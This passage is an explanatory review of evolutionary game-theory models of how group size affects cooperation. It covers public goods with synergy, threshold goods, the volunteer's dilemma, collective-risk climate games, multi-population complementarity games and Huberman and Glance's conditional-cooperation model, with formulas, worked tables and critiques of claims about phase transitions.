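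Diminishing returns may also explain some cheating in nature. Hauert and colleagues cite an experiment by Greig and Travisano in which yeast cells that produced no enzyme did better only when a substantial fraction of the population produced it. In the standard game with r below n, cheats would do better at any frequency, so the result fits the snowdrift game. For most species, researchers have not measured payoffs well enough to say which game applies. Sticklebacks, for example, approach a predator in pairs to inspect it, and researchers have not settled whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game, despite years of experiments.

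### Increasing returns

With r = 5 and δ = 1.2, cooperation takes over from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors in groups of up to five. In larger groups, a lone cooperator gets back less than it contributes, but a member of a fully cooperating group still gains from contributing.

| Group size n | Return on a unit when nobody else cooperates | Return when everybody else cooperates | Cooperators needed at the start |
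|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.07 | any |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.07 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 2.24 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.58 | 40% |
| 13 | 0.38 | 3.43 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 7.99 | 38% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 758 | 24% |

Full cooperation is stable at every group size. Group size affects only whether cooperation can get started. A population that learned to cooperate in groups of five would keep cooperating in groups of fifty, but a population of defectors in groups of fifty would keep defecting.

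Hauert and colleagues conclude that smaller groups favour cooperation here too, because they need a smaller fraction of cooperators at the start. This is true for the groups of two to ten in their diagram, but under their formula the required fraction peaks at thirteen members when r = 5 and then declines. It declines because the value of contributions grows exponentially with the number of cooperators. With δ = 1.2, the fiftieth cooperator adds about 7,600 times as much as the first, and few real goods behave like that. The formula is more believable for small groups, where the conclusion holds.

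A weaker synergy produces hysteresis in group size. With r = 5 and δ = 1.07, cooperation spreads from a few players in groups of up to five, and full cooperation remains stable in groups of up to eight. If groups grow from eight members to nine, cooperation collapses, and shrinking them back to eight does not restore it. Cooperation recovers only if groups shrink to five and a few cooperators have survived to be copied. It also becomes fragile well before groups reach nine. It survives a disturbance only if at least 53% of players still cooperate in groups of six, 82% in groups of seven and 99% in groups of eight. If players sometimes switched strategies at random, the collapse would come at a smaller group size.

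### Goods that need several contributors

The values that successive cooperators add need not follow a geometric pattern. Hauert and colleagues note that if these values are arbitrary, the population can have up to n − 1 mixed equilibria. Llabrés and colleagues find two mixed equilibria when discounted and synergistic games of different sizes coexist. An all-or-nothing good also has two, because only one contribution in the sequence adds any value.

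Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study a good that a group obtains only if at least θ of its n members contribute. Contributors do not get their money back if the group falls short. Let c be the cost of contributing, as a fraction of the benefit that each member gets from the good. A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly θ − 1 of the other n − 1 members contribute. In random groups, the probability of this is

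π(x) = C(n − 1, θ − 1) x^(θ−1) (1 − x)^(n−θ)

where C(n − 1, θ − 1) is the number of ways to choose θ − 1 people from n − 1. In units of the benefit, the payoff difference is

P_C − P_D = π(x) − c

If two contributors are enough, this becomes (n − 1)x(1 − x)^(n−2) − c. The probability of being decisive is zero when nobody else contributes, because one contribution is too few. It is also zero when everybody else does, since the group then gets the good anyway (for n of at least three). In between, it peaks at x = 1/(n − 1), where its value is

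[(n − 2)/(n − 1)]^(n−2)

If c is above this peak, contributing always yields less than free-riding. The peak falls as the group grows, from 0.5 for three members to 0.444 for four, 0.422 for five and 0.390 for ten, and approaches 1/e (about 0.368) from above. A good with c = 0.45 therefore has a critical group size, since groups of three can sustain it but larger groups cannot. With c = 0.35, a mixed equilibrium exists in groups of any size.

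### Why the collapse is abrupt

The curve π(x) is hump-shaped, and it crosses the horizontal line at c twice if c is below its peak. To the left of the lower crossing, contributors earn less than defectors and die out. Between the crossings they earn more and spread, and to the right of the upper crossing they earn less again. The upper crossing is therefore a stable mixture of contributors and defectors, and the lower one is the fraction of contributors that a population needs to reach it.

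As groups grow, the hump sinks towards the line, and the crossings move together, meet and vanish. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. For groups of three that need two contributors, the crossings have a simple formula:

x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c)

The crossings meet at x = ½ when c reaches 0.5. The stable fraction of contributors then drops abruptly from about half to zero. For general θ, the crossings meet at x = (θ − 1)/(n − 1). At c = 0.45, just short of the fold, 66% of players contribute in groups of three, and 73% of groups get the good. In groups of four, both figures are zero.

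With c = 0.35 there is no collapse, but the good still becomes less reliable as groups grow.

| Group size n | Stable fraction of contributors | Fraction needed at the start | Groups that get the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 51% |
| very large | near 0 | near 0 | 39% |

Larger groups need a smaller fraction of contributors at the start because they have more members who might supply the second contribution. At every group size, the fraction needed works out to about 0.7 contributors per group. Larger groups are therefore easier to get started, although they end up doing worse.

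Nöldeke and Peña prove that the fraction of contributors, the success rate and the average payoff at the stable mixture all fall with group size for any θ above 1. Earlier work by Hindriks and Pancs had called the effect on success indeterminate, because a larger group has more potential contributors but each is less willing to contribute. In one example, where a group needs six contributors and c = 0.2, about 96% of players contribute in groups of seven and 25% in groups of 22. Adding a 23rd member reduces the success rate from 47% to zero.

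This example shows both effects that Olson claimed, a gradual decline and then a collapse. But if the cost c is below the limit that the peak approaches in very large groups (0.368 for θ = 2 and 0.175 for θ = 6), the decline never ends in collapse.

If θ = 2 and the cost c is below about 0.11, the average number of contributors rises with group size once groups are large enough, even though the success rate keeps falling. The number of contributors varies more around its average when many members each contribute rarely, so larger groups more often have too few contributors or more than they need.

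Cooperation is harder to restore than with synergy. When θ is 2 or more, a lone contributor achieves nothing, so full defection is stable at every group size and shrinking the groups does not bring cooperation back by itself. For c = 0.45 and groups of three, at least 34% of players would also have to start contributing.

Refunds would remove this trap, because a lone contributor risks nothing if contributors get their money back whenever the group falls short. Nöldeke and Peña credit Palfrey and Rosenthal with showing in 1984 that, with refunds, a mixed equilibrium exists at every group size for any c below 1. Naming exactly θ contributors would also help, because each of them would be decisive and additional members would do no harm. The critical sizes apply to groups that cannot organise themselves in this way, since the analysis assumes that all members contribute with the same probability,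 as strangers in random groups might.

### When the number required grows with the group

So far θ has stayed fixed as groups grew, which suits a task of fixed size. For other tasks, the number required grows with the group. Nöldeke and Peña cite an argument by Palfrey and Rosenthal that if θ is a constant proportion of n, the mixed equilibrium always disappears in large enough groups.

*The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) models groups that succeed as long as no more than a fixed number of members shirk. One example is a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored the security rules. If the group can tolerate one shirker, the mathematics is the same as for two required contributors, with the roles of contributor and shirker swapped. At c = 0.35, the stable fraction of contributors now rises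 with group size, from 77% in groups of three to 93% in groups of ten, and the success rate barely changes. But the fraction of contributors needed at the start to reach that stable level rises from 23% to 83%, and it approaches 100% as groups grow further. A large organisation could therefore maintain such a good almost indefinitely, but could hardly establish it from scratch.

### When one volunteer is enough

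The case θ = 1 is the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann introduced in 1985. An example is a crime with several witnesses, any one of whom could call the police. A player is decisive if nobody else volunteers, which has probability (1 − x)^(n−1). Setting this equal to c gives

x* = 1 − c^(1/(n−1))

A lone volunteer secures the whole benefit, so volunteers always spread when rare and full defection is unstable. The stable mixture also has no second mixed equilibrium to merge with, so the fraction of volunteers declines smoothly with group size and never reaches zero. The probability that nobody in a group volunteers is c^(n/(n−1)), which rises from c² in pairs towards c in very large groups. The average payoff is 1 − c at every size. When the good needs two contributors instead of one, cooperation can collapse rather than decline gradually.

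In *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie and Franzen (1998) let volunteers split the cost. For instance, bystanders who confront an attacker together each run less risk, and people who clean a community centre together each have less to do. If everyone else in the group volunteers with probability x, a volunteer's expected cost is c[1 − (1 − x)^n]/(nx) instead of c. Setting this equal to (1 − x)^(n−1) gives the equilibrium. The table compares the two versions at c = 0.35.

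| Group size n | Volunteers, full cost | Groups that succeed | Volunteers, shared cost | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 88% | 79% | 96% |
| 3 | 41% | 79% | 56% | 92% |
| 10 | 11% | 69% | 18% | 86% |
| very large | near 0 | 65% | near 0 | 84% |

Cost sharing does not solve the problem in large groups. Each volunteer's share would be tiny if many people volunteered, but few do. At c = 0.35, even a very large group has fewer than two volunteers on average. Weesie and Franzen calculate that sharing raises the success rate by at most about 21 percentage points, and success still falls with group size. As with threshold goods, the failures come from a lack of coordination. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) notes that when players do not randomise, every equilibrium of the one-shot game has exactly one volunteer.

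### Rewards that reverse the effect of group size

In *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013) add a reward that the volunteers in a group divide among themselves. If the total reward exceeds the cost of volunteering, a lone volunteer has a net gain, so full defection is no longer stable. A group of volunteers too small to produce the good can then persist on the reward alone.

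Suppose the group needs five volunteers, c = 0.2, and the total reward is 15% of the cost of everyone volunteering. In groups of eight, a population that starts with few volunteers settles at 5% volunteering. As the groups grow, this share rises to 8% in groups of nine and 11% in groups of ten. It then jumps to 56% in groups of eleven, because there are now enough volunteers for their contributions to be decisive fairly often. If the groups then shrink again, volunteering keeps rising, to 62% in groups of ten, 68% in groups of nine and 76% in groups of eight.

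This is hysteresis in group size, but in the opposite direction from Hardin's tragedy, because making groups larger restores cooperation. This happens partly because the reward grows with the group. Chen and colleagues set the reward at a fixed proportion of the total possible cost, so a group of eleven receives 37.5% more than a group of eight. A sponsor with a fixed budget could not count on the same effect.

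### Collective risk and small groups

People often contribute to avoid a loss, as with flood defences or cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) model this as a threshold game. Each player starts with an endowment, and cooperators give up a fixed fraction of it. If a group has fewer than θ cooperators, there is a certain probability, called the risk, that all its members lose whatever they have left.

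A decisive contribution saves the player from that risk, so the payoff difference has the same form as before. It is proportional to

π(x) × risk − (fraction contributed)

The game behaves like a threshold good with c equal to the fraction contributed divided by the risk. In Santos and Pacheco's main example, groups of six need three cooperators, who each give a tenth of their endowment. The peak of π(x) is 0.346, so cooperation is possible only if the risk is above 0.1/0.346, or about 29%. At a risk of 50%, the stable mixture has 63% cooperators, and a population must start with at least 20% to reach it. At a risk of 100%, the figures are 74% and 12%. Risk is thus a control parameter with its own fold, so cooperation can collapse without any change in group size if people come to believe that a disaster is less likely.

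Santos and Pacheco studied group size in a population of 50 whose members imitate each other under the Fermi rule (K = 0.2) and switch strategy at random with probability 0.01. They compared groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48, with c = 0.1. In one version every group needed two cooperators, and in the other each group needed half its members to cooperate. Cooperation was most common in the smallest groups in both versions, but it declined less steeply with group size when the requirement grew with the group.

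The equations for an infinite population show the same pattern. They also give the success rate, which tells a different story.

| Group size n | Cooperators, two needed | Groups that succeed | Cooperators, half needed | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 70% | 94% |
| 12 | 29% | 91% | 65% | 91% |
| 24 | 15% | 89% | 58% | 85% |
| 48 | 7% | 88% | 53% | 71% |

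When two cooperators are enough, most of the fall in cooperation is harmless, because a group of 48 needs only 4% of its members to cooperate. The success rate drops by nine percentage points. When half the members must cooperate, the fraction of cooperators falls less, but failures become about ten times as common. The fraction of cooperators, the usual order parameter, is therefore a poor guide to whether groups of different sizes avoid disaster. The version that requires half the members also has a critical size, since the mixed equilibrium disappears in even-sized groups of more than 64.

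The small population affects these results in two ways. With 50 players, a group of 48 contains nearly all of a contributor's rivals, which hurts cooperators here as it does in the standard game. Some of the decline in the largest groups would therefore disappear in a larger population. The small population also makes it easier to escape from defection. In groups of six, Santos and Pacheco found that when risk was high the population spent most of its time with cooperators in the majority, wherever it started. At a risk of 100%, the barrier is 12% cooperators, or about six of the 50 players, and random switching can produce that many. In a population of 5,000 the barrier would be about 600 cooperators, and random switching would take far longer to reach it.

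Santos and Pacheco argue that regional climate agreements among a few countries may work better than world summits. The model supports this for dangers that each group can avert by itself, because a group that meets its target is safe whatever the others do. But a region that cuts its emissions is still at risk if other regions fail to cut theirs.

The model also treats risk as fixed. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that nearly all work on this game does the same, although perceived risk is likely to change as countries adopt and carry out policies. If success made people feel safer, the ratio of cost to risk would rise, and a cooperating population would move towards the fold at which cooperation collapses.

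## A shared target that only some players pay for

In the threshold goods above, every contributor gives the same fixed amount and all players come from one population. *The tragedy of the commons in a multi-population complementarity game* (Jost and Li, 2010) instead lets players choose how much to offer and forms each group by taking one member from each of several populations, so the group size n is also the number of populations. For example, a repair might need money from an owner, a tenant and an insurer. Every group has one of each, and tenants compete only with other tenants.

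Jost and Li find that with four or more populations, some can stop contributing altogether while the rest make the whole contribution. They describe this as a phase transition towards the tragedy of the commons.

### Dividing a bill of 12

Let T be the target, which Jost and Li write as K. Each player offers a whole number from 0 to T without knowing the other offers. If the offers add up to at least T, each player receives T minus their own offer. If they fall short, nobody receives anything or loses their offer.

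Suppose T = 12 and four players offer 3 each, so each receives 9. A player who offers 4 receives only 8, because 3 was already enough to reach the target. A player who offers 2 receives nothing, because the group is now one unit short. The same reasoning applies to offers of 0, 4, 4 and 4, or even 0, 0, 1 and 11. Each offer exactly fills the gap that the others leave, so a player who changes their offer alone ends up worse off.

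The exception is a group in which one player offers all 12. That player receives nothing and would still receive nothing by offering less, so the offer can drift. With at least two contributors, every player receives something, and any contributor who offered less would lose it. Game theorists call an equilibrium strict if every change by a single player makes that player worse off. Jost and Li (2010) point out in *Learning, evolution and population dynamics* that, in games between populations, strict equilibria are exactly the stable states of the replicator equation. Equal sharing therefore remains stable with four populations or forty, as long as T divides evenly.

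Everyone offering nothing is also an equilibrium, but a weak one. As in other threshold goods with refunds, players lose nothing if their offers fail, so a player can offer half the target and gain whenever another player mutates to offer the other half.

### The simulations

In Jost and Li's simulations, all populations had the same rules and settings, and 1% of players mutated. With two or three populations, each contributed an equal share of the target. With four, one ended up contributing nothing and the other three made all the contributions. With five, up to two contributed nothing.

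Jost and Li found the threshold by simulation, not derivation, but a calculation in their two-population paper may explain it. If a partner's offer is equally likely to take any value, a player should offer about half of T, since a lower offer fails too often and a higher one gives too much away.

The same calculation works for larger groups. If all the other n − 1 offers are random and T is large, a player who offers a fraction q of the target earns on average

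T(1 − q)[1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)/(n − 1)!]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the group reaches the target. Average earnings peak where

(1 − q)^(n−1) = (n − 1)!/n

The right-hand side is 1/2 for two populations, 2/3 for three and 3/2 for four. The left-hand side cannot exceed 1, so with four populations there is no such peak, and the best opening offer is zero.

| Populations n | Groups that succeed if all offers are random | Groups that succeed if one player offers nothing | Best opening offer |
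|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0.50T |
| 3 | 83% | 50% | 0.18T |
| 4 | 96% | 83% | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 0 |

The switch to zero falls between three and four populations, as in the simulations. But the calculation covers only the first generation. Once all four populations cut their offers, groups start to fail and some players have to contribute more again. A population that has already lost nearly all its contributors will probably be the slowest to respond, leaving the others to fill the gap. That would explain why one population stays at zero, but it is a guess about the later stages.

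### Generation length and population size

Populations in the model stop contributing only for certain parameter values, including those for population size relative to T and the length of a generation. The length of a generation is the number of rounds players complete before selection compares their total earnings.

Luck matters a lot when a generation lasts only one round. A player who offers nothing and lands in a successful group earns T, more than any contributor can. Jost and Li argue that in each short generation some player is likely to succeed with an offer very favourable to itself, so a quickly evolving population can settle on that offer before its partners have adapted, and the partners then have to accept it. In their simulations of two populations with fixed offers but different generation lengths, one-round generations did best.

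Over a long generation, luck averages out. In three populations with random offers, a player who offers nothing earns 0.50T per round on average, compared with 0.54T for the best offer, so players who offer nothing slowly disappear when generations are long. After a single round, however, half of the players who offered nothing have the highest possible score.

Population size matters because it determines how often a player meets a given mutant. Suppose two populations have settled on a division, and one mutant in the second offers a unit less than usual. A player in the first can either offer one unit more in every round or keep the usual offer and lose the entire gain whenever they meet the mutant. With 400 players in the mutant's population, that happens once in 400 rounds on average. If T is 50 and both sides normally offer 25, keeping the usual offer loses about 0.06 units per round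 on average, while offering more loses about one. Offering more is better only if the usual gain (25 here) is larger than the number of players in the mutant's population. Jost and Li use a similar argument to conclude that large populations should not adapt to rare mutants. In populations that are small relative to T, a single mutant could shift the division.

A small population may also start without free-riders. If T is 50, there are 51 possible offers, so a population of 400 with random offers starts with about eight players who offer nothing. A population of 50 has a 37% chance of starting with none, in which case free-riders can appear only by mutation.

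### Why separate populations drift apart

Burdens can become unequal even in a much simpler game. Jost and Li, in *Individual strategies in complementarity games and population dynamics*, consider two populations whose members can offer only 1 or 2 towards a target of 3. Let x and y be the fractions of the two populations that offer 2. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

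If both players came from the same population, y would equal x, and the population would settle at half generous and half stingy. With two populations, that balance is unstable. If the first population becomes slightly stingier, generosity earns more than stinginess in the second. The second population then becomes more generous, which makes stinginess even more profitable in the first. Whichever population starts with fewer generous members ends up with none, and everyone in the other population pays 2.

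Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the rules are the same for every population but the outcome is not. It is unavoidable in this example, because the players cannot split 3 equally in whole units. When Jost and Li allow offers of 1, 2 or 3 towards a target of 4, all three exact divisions are stable, and more starting points lead to the equal one than to either of the others. An offer of 2 earns 4/3 on average against an even mix of offers, while offers of 1 and 3 each earn 1. The unequal outcome with four populations is more surprising than the one in the smallest game, because a stable equal division was available to the four populations.

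Group size can also affect who ends up contributing. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) models two species that can each be generous or selfish towards the other. One species ends up generous and the other selfish. The unstable balance between these outcomes lies at 67% generous in two-player games and at 6.3% in twenty-player games. If one species evolves eight times more slowly, most starting points favour the slower species in the two-player game but the faster one in the twenty-player game. Gokhale and Traulsen find that speed gives neither species an advantage when the balance is at 50%. This agrees with Jost and Li, whose smallest game has its balance there and gives the slower population no advantage.

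### Does the phase-transition label fit?

Jost and Li's result has no established order parameter. A natural candidate, which they did not measure, is the share of populations that contribute nothing. The last column of the table gives the largest share possible in a strict equilibrium, where at least two populations must contribute.

| Populations n | Share contributing nothing in the simulations | Largest possible share |
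|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | up to 2/5 | 3/5 |

With two populations, the rules guarantee that the share of free-riders is zero, because a lone contributor would have no reason to keep contributing. The zero for three populations is a finding, since two could have contributed while the third did not. With four populations, the smallest possible change in the share is one quarter, so the series can't show whether the transition is continuous.

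The measure is also crude. With a target of 50, offers of 1, 16, 16 and 17 count as no free-riding, while offers of 0, 16, 17 and 17 count as one free-riding population in four. The spread of offers across populations would be a better order parameter because it would capture the inequality in both cases.

A more serious difficulty is that equal sharing never becomes unstable. When iron cools through its critical temperature without an external field, the unmagnetised state becomes unstable. In Jost and Li's game, however, equal and unequal divisions are both stable on either side of the supposed threshold. Going from three to four populations changes only the division that evolution reaches from a random start. Economists would call this equilibrium selection.

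The outcome also depends on the order in which populations arrive. Suppose two populations share the target equally and a third joins whose members all contribute nothing. The first two already meet the target, so the newcomers have no reason to start contributing. Three populations can therefore end up with a free-rider if they arrive one after another, even though they share equally when they start together. This resembles hysteresis, and four is therefore not a critical number for every starting point.

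To establish a transition in the physicists' sense, Jost and Li would have had to measure how often four populations end up with a free-rider, and whether that frequency changes more sharply in larger populations. They report only a few runs, with no scaling with population size and no critical exponents. A few runs can mislead when several outcomes are stable. For example, if all of five runs produced a free-riding population, the true chance of that outcome could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

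"Tragedy" fits the result even less well. With T = 12 and four populations, equal sharing gives each player 9. If one population contributes nothing, its members receive 12 and the others receive 8, but the total is still 36. With five populations, two of which contribute nothing, each remaining contribution rises from 2.4 to 4, while the total stays at 48. The outcome is unfair, but the collective benefit does not collapse. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) uses the phrase in its usual sense, for selfish behaviour that ultimately destroys the collective benefit.

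The payoffs in Jost and Li's game make such a collapse unlikely. If a group contributes T units in total, each of its n members receives a benefit of T. This is equivalent to a multiplication factor of r = n, so r/n stays at 1 as groups grow.

### A measured break in symmetry

Hauert and Szabó measured a transition of this kind in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species* (2024). They placed two identical species each on its own square grid, one above the other. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the five nearest members of the other species, but competes only with the four nearest members of its own. In well-mixed populations, cooperation in this game dies out in both species, however large the benefit.

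On the grids, both species cooperate equally often when the cost is between about 0.2% and 2.3% of the benefit. Below a critical point of about 0.217%, one species cooperates more than the other. Hauert and Szabó use this difference in cooperation as the order parameter. Near the critical point, it grows as the distance from that point raised to the power 1/8, as magnetisation does in the two-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. Halving the distance therefore reduces the difference by only about 8%. The fluctuations also fit the Ising exponent of 7/4. Hauert and Szabó used grids up to 1,800 sites wide and averaged over as many as ten million steps.

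Average cooperation across the two species stays at about 50%, so the burden again shifts between them without shrinking. When cooperation requires less sacrifice, bursts of mutual defection occur, and below a ratio of about 0.0004 these usually end with one species cooperating fully and the other not at all.

### Unequal groups in the standard game

Unequal groups can also persist in the standard public goods game if membership is permanent. *Replicator population dynamics of group (n-agent) interactions* (Artiges, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2019) divides a population into m groups of n players. Players earn their payoffs in their own group, but they may copy anyone in the population who earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

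If all groups start at the same level of cooperation, short of full cooperation, they decline together to zero. But suppose one group cooperates fully. Its members earn r − 1, while a free-rider in a group with a fraction p of cooperators earns rp. As long as p is below 1 − 1/r, the free-rider earns less. Members of the cooperative group then have no reason to copy free-riders, while free-riders elsewhere sometimes copy them. If f groups cooperate fully, this influence balances the pull of defection in the remaining groups at

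p = f(r − 1)/(m − f + fr)

When r = 6 and one of six groups is fully cooperative, the other five settle at 45% cooperators. Members of the cooperative group earn 5, compared with 2.7 for free-riders and 1.7 for cooperators in the other groups. The group that contributes most therefore earns most, whereas in Jost and Li's game the populations that contribute nothing do better.

One of the mixed groups can also settle at a higher level, about 71%. At that level, its cooperators earn more than the free-riders in the lower groups, so they no longer copy those free-riders. In simulations with groups of 200, the mixed groups occasionally swapped levels, but with groups of 1,000, one group stayed at the higher level.

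These states are metastable. If chance pushes cooperation in a mixed group above 1 − 1/r, or 83% in this example, its free-riders earn more than the members of the fully cooperative group. Those members start to copy them, and cooperation can collapse everywhere. Artiges and colleagues find that the fraction of cooperators in a group typically fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), which is 3.5 percentage points in groups of 200 but 16 in groups of ten. They warn that groups of about ten may therefore collapse. Larger groups protect cooperation in this model, contrary to Olson's claim, because group size affects random fluctuations but not the balance between the strategies.

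However, the inequality arose only because the simulations started with a fully cooperative group. Without one, the whole population ends in defection. When r is below n, a single member of the cooperative group who randomly tries defecting earns more than anyone else in the population, and others start to copy. The 1% mutation rate in Jost and Li's simulations would quickly destroy such a group, but the unequal divisions in their simulations survive it because a player who departs from the division earns less.

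## Repeated interaction and the sizes at which cooperation stops being stable

People who share a pasture or an office for years react to what the others did earlier. This gives each of them a reason to contribute, because if one stops contributing, the others may too. Players in most of the models so far do not react this way, but Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Diversity and Collective Action*, modelled a group whose members do, and found three critical sizes. Between the smallest and the largest, the group can either cooperate or defect, depending on its history.

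### A rule for conditional cooperation

A single group of n members plays the public goods game repeatedly. A contribution costs its maker c and adds b to the pot, so the multiplication factor r is b/c. Each member reviews their choice α times per unit of time on average. Members can work out from their own earnings the fraction f of the group that contributed a short time earlier.

The member then looks ahead, making two assumptions. The first is that the game will last about H units of time (the horizon), so a payoff t units ahead counts only e^(−t/H) as much as a payoff now. The second is that the rest of the group will gradually follow the member's example, good or bad, at a rate αf/n. The member therefore expects to have less influence in a large group, where one person's choice barely changes anyone's earnings, and when few members contribute.

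On these assumptions, the level of cooperation after a contribution will differ from the level after a refusal. The gap starts at 1/n, which is the member's own contribution, and grows towards 1:

1 − (1 − 1/n)e^(−αft/n)

At each moment, contributing is worth b times this gap, minus the cost c. Added up over the discounted future, that comes to

H(b − c) − Hb(n − 1)/(n + Hαf)

which is positive if f is greater than

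f_crit = (nc − b)/(Hα(b − c))

or, in terms of the multiplication factor, (n − r)/(Hα(r − 1)).

Members contribute if they observe more than this fraction contributing, and free-ride if they observe less. Huberman and Glance compare the rule to tit-for-tat, the two-player strategy of copying the other player's last move. If members care only about the present, H is close to zero and the rule reduces to the one-shot threshold, n = r.

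### Three critical sizes

As n grows, f_crit rises, so larger groups need more visible cooperation to keep their members contributing. At f_crit = 1, even a fully cooperating group no longer persuades them. This happens at

n = r + Hα(r − 1)

At f_crit = 1/n, a single contributor is enough to persuade everyone else, so defection cannot last in groups smaller than this. Substituting 1/n for f_crit gives n(n − r) = Hα(r − 1), and the positive solution is

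n = ½[r + √(r² + 4Hα(r − 1))]

The remaining size is where f_crit = 1/2:

n = r + ½Hα(r − 1)

Huberman and Glance use H = 50, α = 1, b = 2.5 and c = 1, so f_crit is (n − 2.5)/75. The three sizes are 10, 40 and 77 (rounded down from 77.5). If they ignored the future, the same members would contribute only in groups of two, because r is 2.5.

| Group size n | What can last | What wins in the long run |
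|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | cooperation | cooperation |
| 11 to 39 | either | cooperation |
| 40 | either | both equally likely |
| 41 to 77 | either | defection |
| 78 or more | defection | defection |

This is hysteresis in group size. A cooperating group can grow to 77 members before cooperation has to collapse, but a group of defectors may have to shrink to ten before cooperation is sure to return. If players are more patient, with a horizon of 500 instead of 50, the upper end of this range rises much more than the lower end, and the three sizes become about 28, 377 and 752.

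To see why 40 is the dividing line, let x be the fraction of members who try to contribute, and let ρ(x) be the probability that a member who reviews the decision at that moment will choose to contribute. Apart from the short delay in information, x changes at the rate

dx/dt = α[ρ(x) − x]

Huberman and Glance turn this into a landscape, which they call the optimality function:

Ω(x) = ∫₀ˣ [y − ρ(y)] dy

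The group moves downhill on this landscape, so it can settle only in the valleys. If members observe the group accurately, ρ is 0 below f_crit and 1 above it. The valley of full defection then has a height of 0, the valley of full cooperation has a height of f_crit − 1/2, and a ridge separates them at x = f_crit. Cooperation has the deeper valley if f_crit is below 1/2, which is the case for groups of fewer than 40. In the long run, the probability of finding the group at x is proportional to e^(−nΩ(x)), so a large group spends almost all its time in the deeper valley.

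The iron bar in an external field behaves similarly. A group of 40 corresponds to a field of zero, where neither direction of magnetization has an advantage. Groups of 10 and 77 correspond to the fields at which the bar can no longer stay magnetized in the less stable direction.

### Long waits and sudden collapses

A group that never made mistakes would stay forever in the valley where it started. In the model, an attempt to contribute succeeds with probability p, and a member who tries to free-ride contributes by accident with probability 1 − p. Members therefore sometimes misjudge how many others are trying to contribute. Usually they soon return to their earlier choice, but once in a long while enough of them switch at the same time to carry the group over the ridge. The average wait is

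constant × e^(nh/σ)

where h is the height of the ridge above the valley and σ measures how imperfect the members' knowledge is. Once the group has crossed, the remaining members switch in a time proportional only to the logarithm of n. An observer would therefore see nothing happen for a long time, followed by a sudden change with no outside cause.

Huberman and Glance simulated the merger of two cooperating groups of six, with a horizon of 9.5 and p = 0.93. In a group of six, f_crit is 0.25 and cooperation is the more stable state. Merging the groups raises f_crit to 0.67 and makes cooperation only metastable. Cooperation still lasted about 5,000 time steps on average, though individual runs ranged from less than 1,000 to more than 10,000. Returning from defection to cooperation would take many orders of magnitude longer.

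The decision rule explains both the long wait and the speed of the collapse. If all twelve members are trying to contribute, a member who reviews the decision switches to free-riding only about 0.4% of the time. If nine are trying, a reviewing member has a 74% chance of contributing, almost the same as the 75% of members already trying to, so the group is at the tipping point between cooperation and defection. With eight, the chance falls to 40%, and the group moves into defection. Three members have to switch to free-riding at about the same time, which rarely happens, but after that the others follow quickly.

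Small changes in accuracy greatly affect how long cooperation lasts. When Huberman and Glance lowered p from 0.93 to 0.91, the ridge became 21% lower and cooperation typically lasted hundreds of steps instead of thousands. With the longer horizon of 50, the ridge disappears at every group size when p is below 0.59. The group then settles at a mixture of contributors and free-riders, with a majority contributing in groups of fewer than 40 and a minority in groups of more than 40. With this much noise, contribution declines gradually as group size increases instead of dropping suddenly.

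Under the exponential formula, larger groups sustain cooperation longer only if f_crit stays the same. If a group grows while its horizon stays fixed, f_crit rises and the ridge gets lower. With accurate observation, the ridge's height above the cooperative valley is (1 − f_crit)²/2. For H = 50, n times this height is 5.0 in a group of 40, 1.6 in a group of 60 and 0.35 in a group of 70. Among groups too large to sustain cooperation indefinitely, the largest should therefore lose it soonest.

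### Diverse beliefs

People differ in how much cooperation they need to see. Huberman and Glance gave each member of the merged group a slightly different threshold, with a spread as large as the error in what members observe. Cooperation then lasted about 1,300 steps on average instead of 5,000. Two independent sources of variation combine as

√(σ² + σ′²)

where σ′ is the spread of thresholds, so this amount of diversity is roughly equivalent to 41% more noise. The critical sizes do not change, because the average threshold is the same, and the collapse is just as abrupt when it comes.

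Larger differences in threshold can split one transition into several. In a group of twelve made up of three factions with thresholds of 0.13, 0.47 and 0.80, the factions started contributing one at a time, from most to least willing, so total contributions rose in steps. The average over many such groups would rise smoothly, even though each faction switched suddenly.

In another simulation, six willing members (threshold 0.37) joined six reluctant ones (0.63). Half the group free-rode on the other half for a long time, then the whole group shifted to either full cooperation or full defection with equal probability. Huberman and Glance conclude that diversity improved the chances of cooperation, because a uniform group with a threshold of 0.57 would usually defect. But the two thresholds average 0.50, and a uniform group with that threshold would also be equally likely to end in cooperation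 or defection. The comparison does show that diversity can keep a group divided for longer.

### What the members believe

Members of these groups contribute because they expect others to follow their example, and the model includes no check on whether this expectation is right. If they instead copied whoever earned more, cooperation would die out, as it does whenever a whole population shares one pot.

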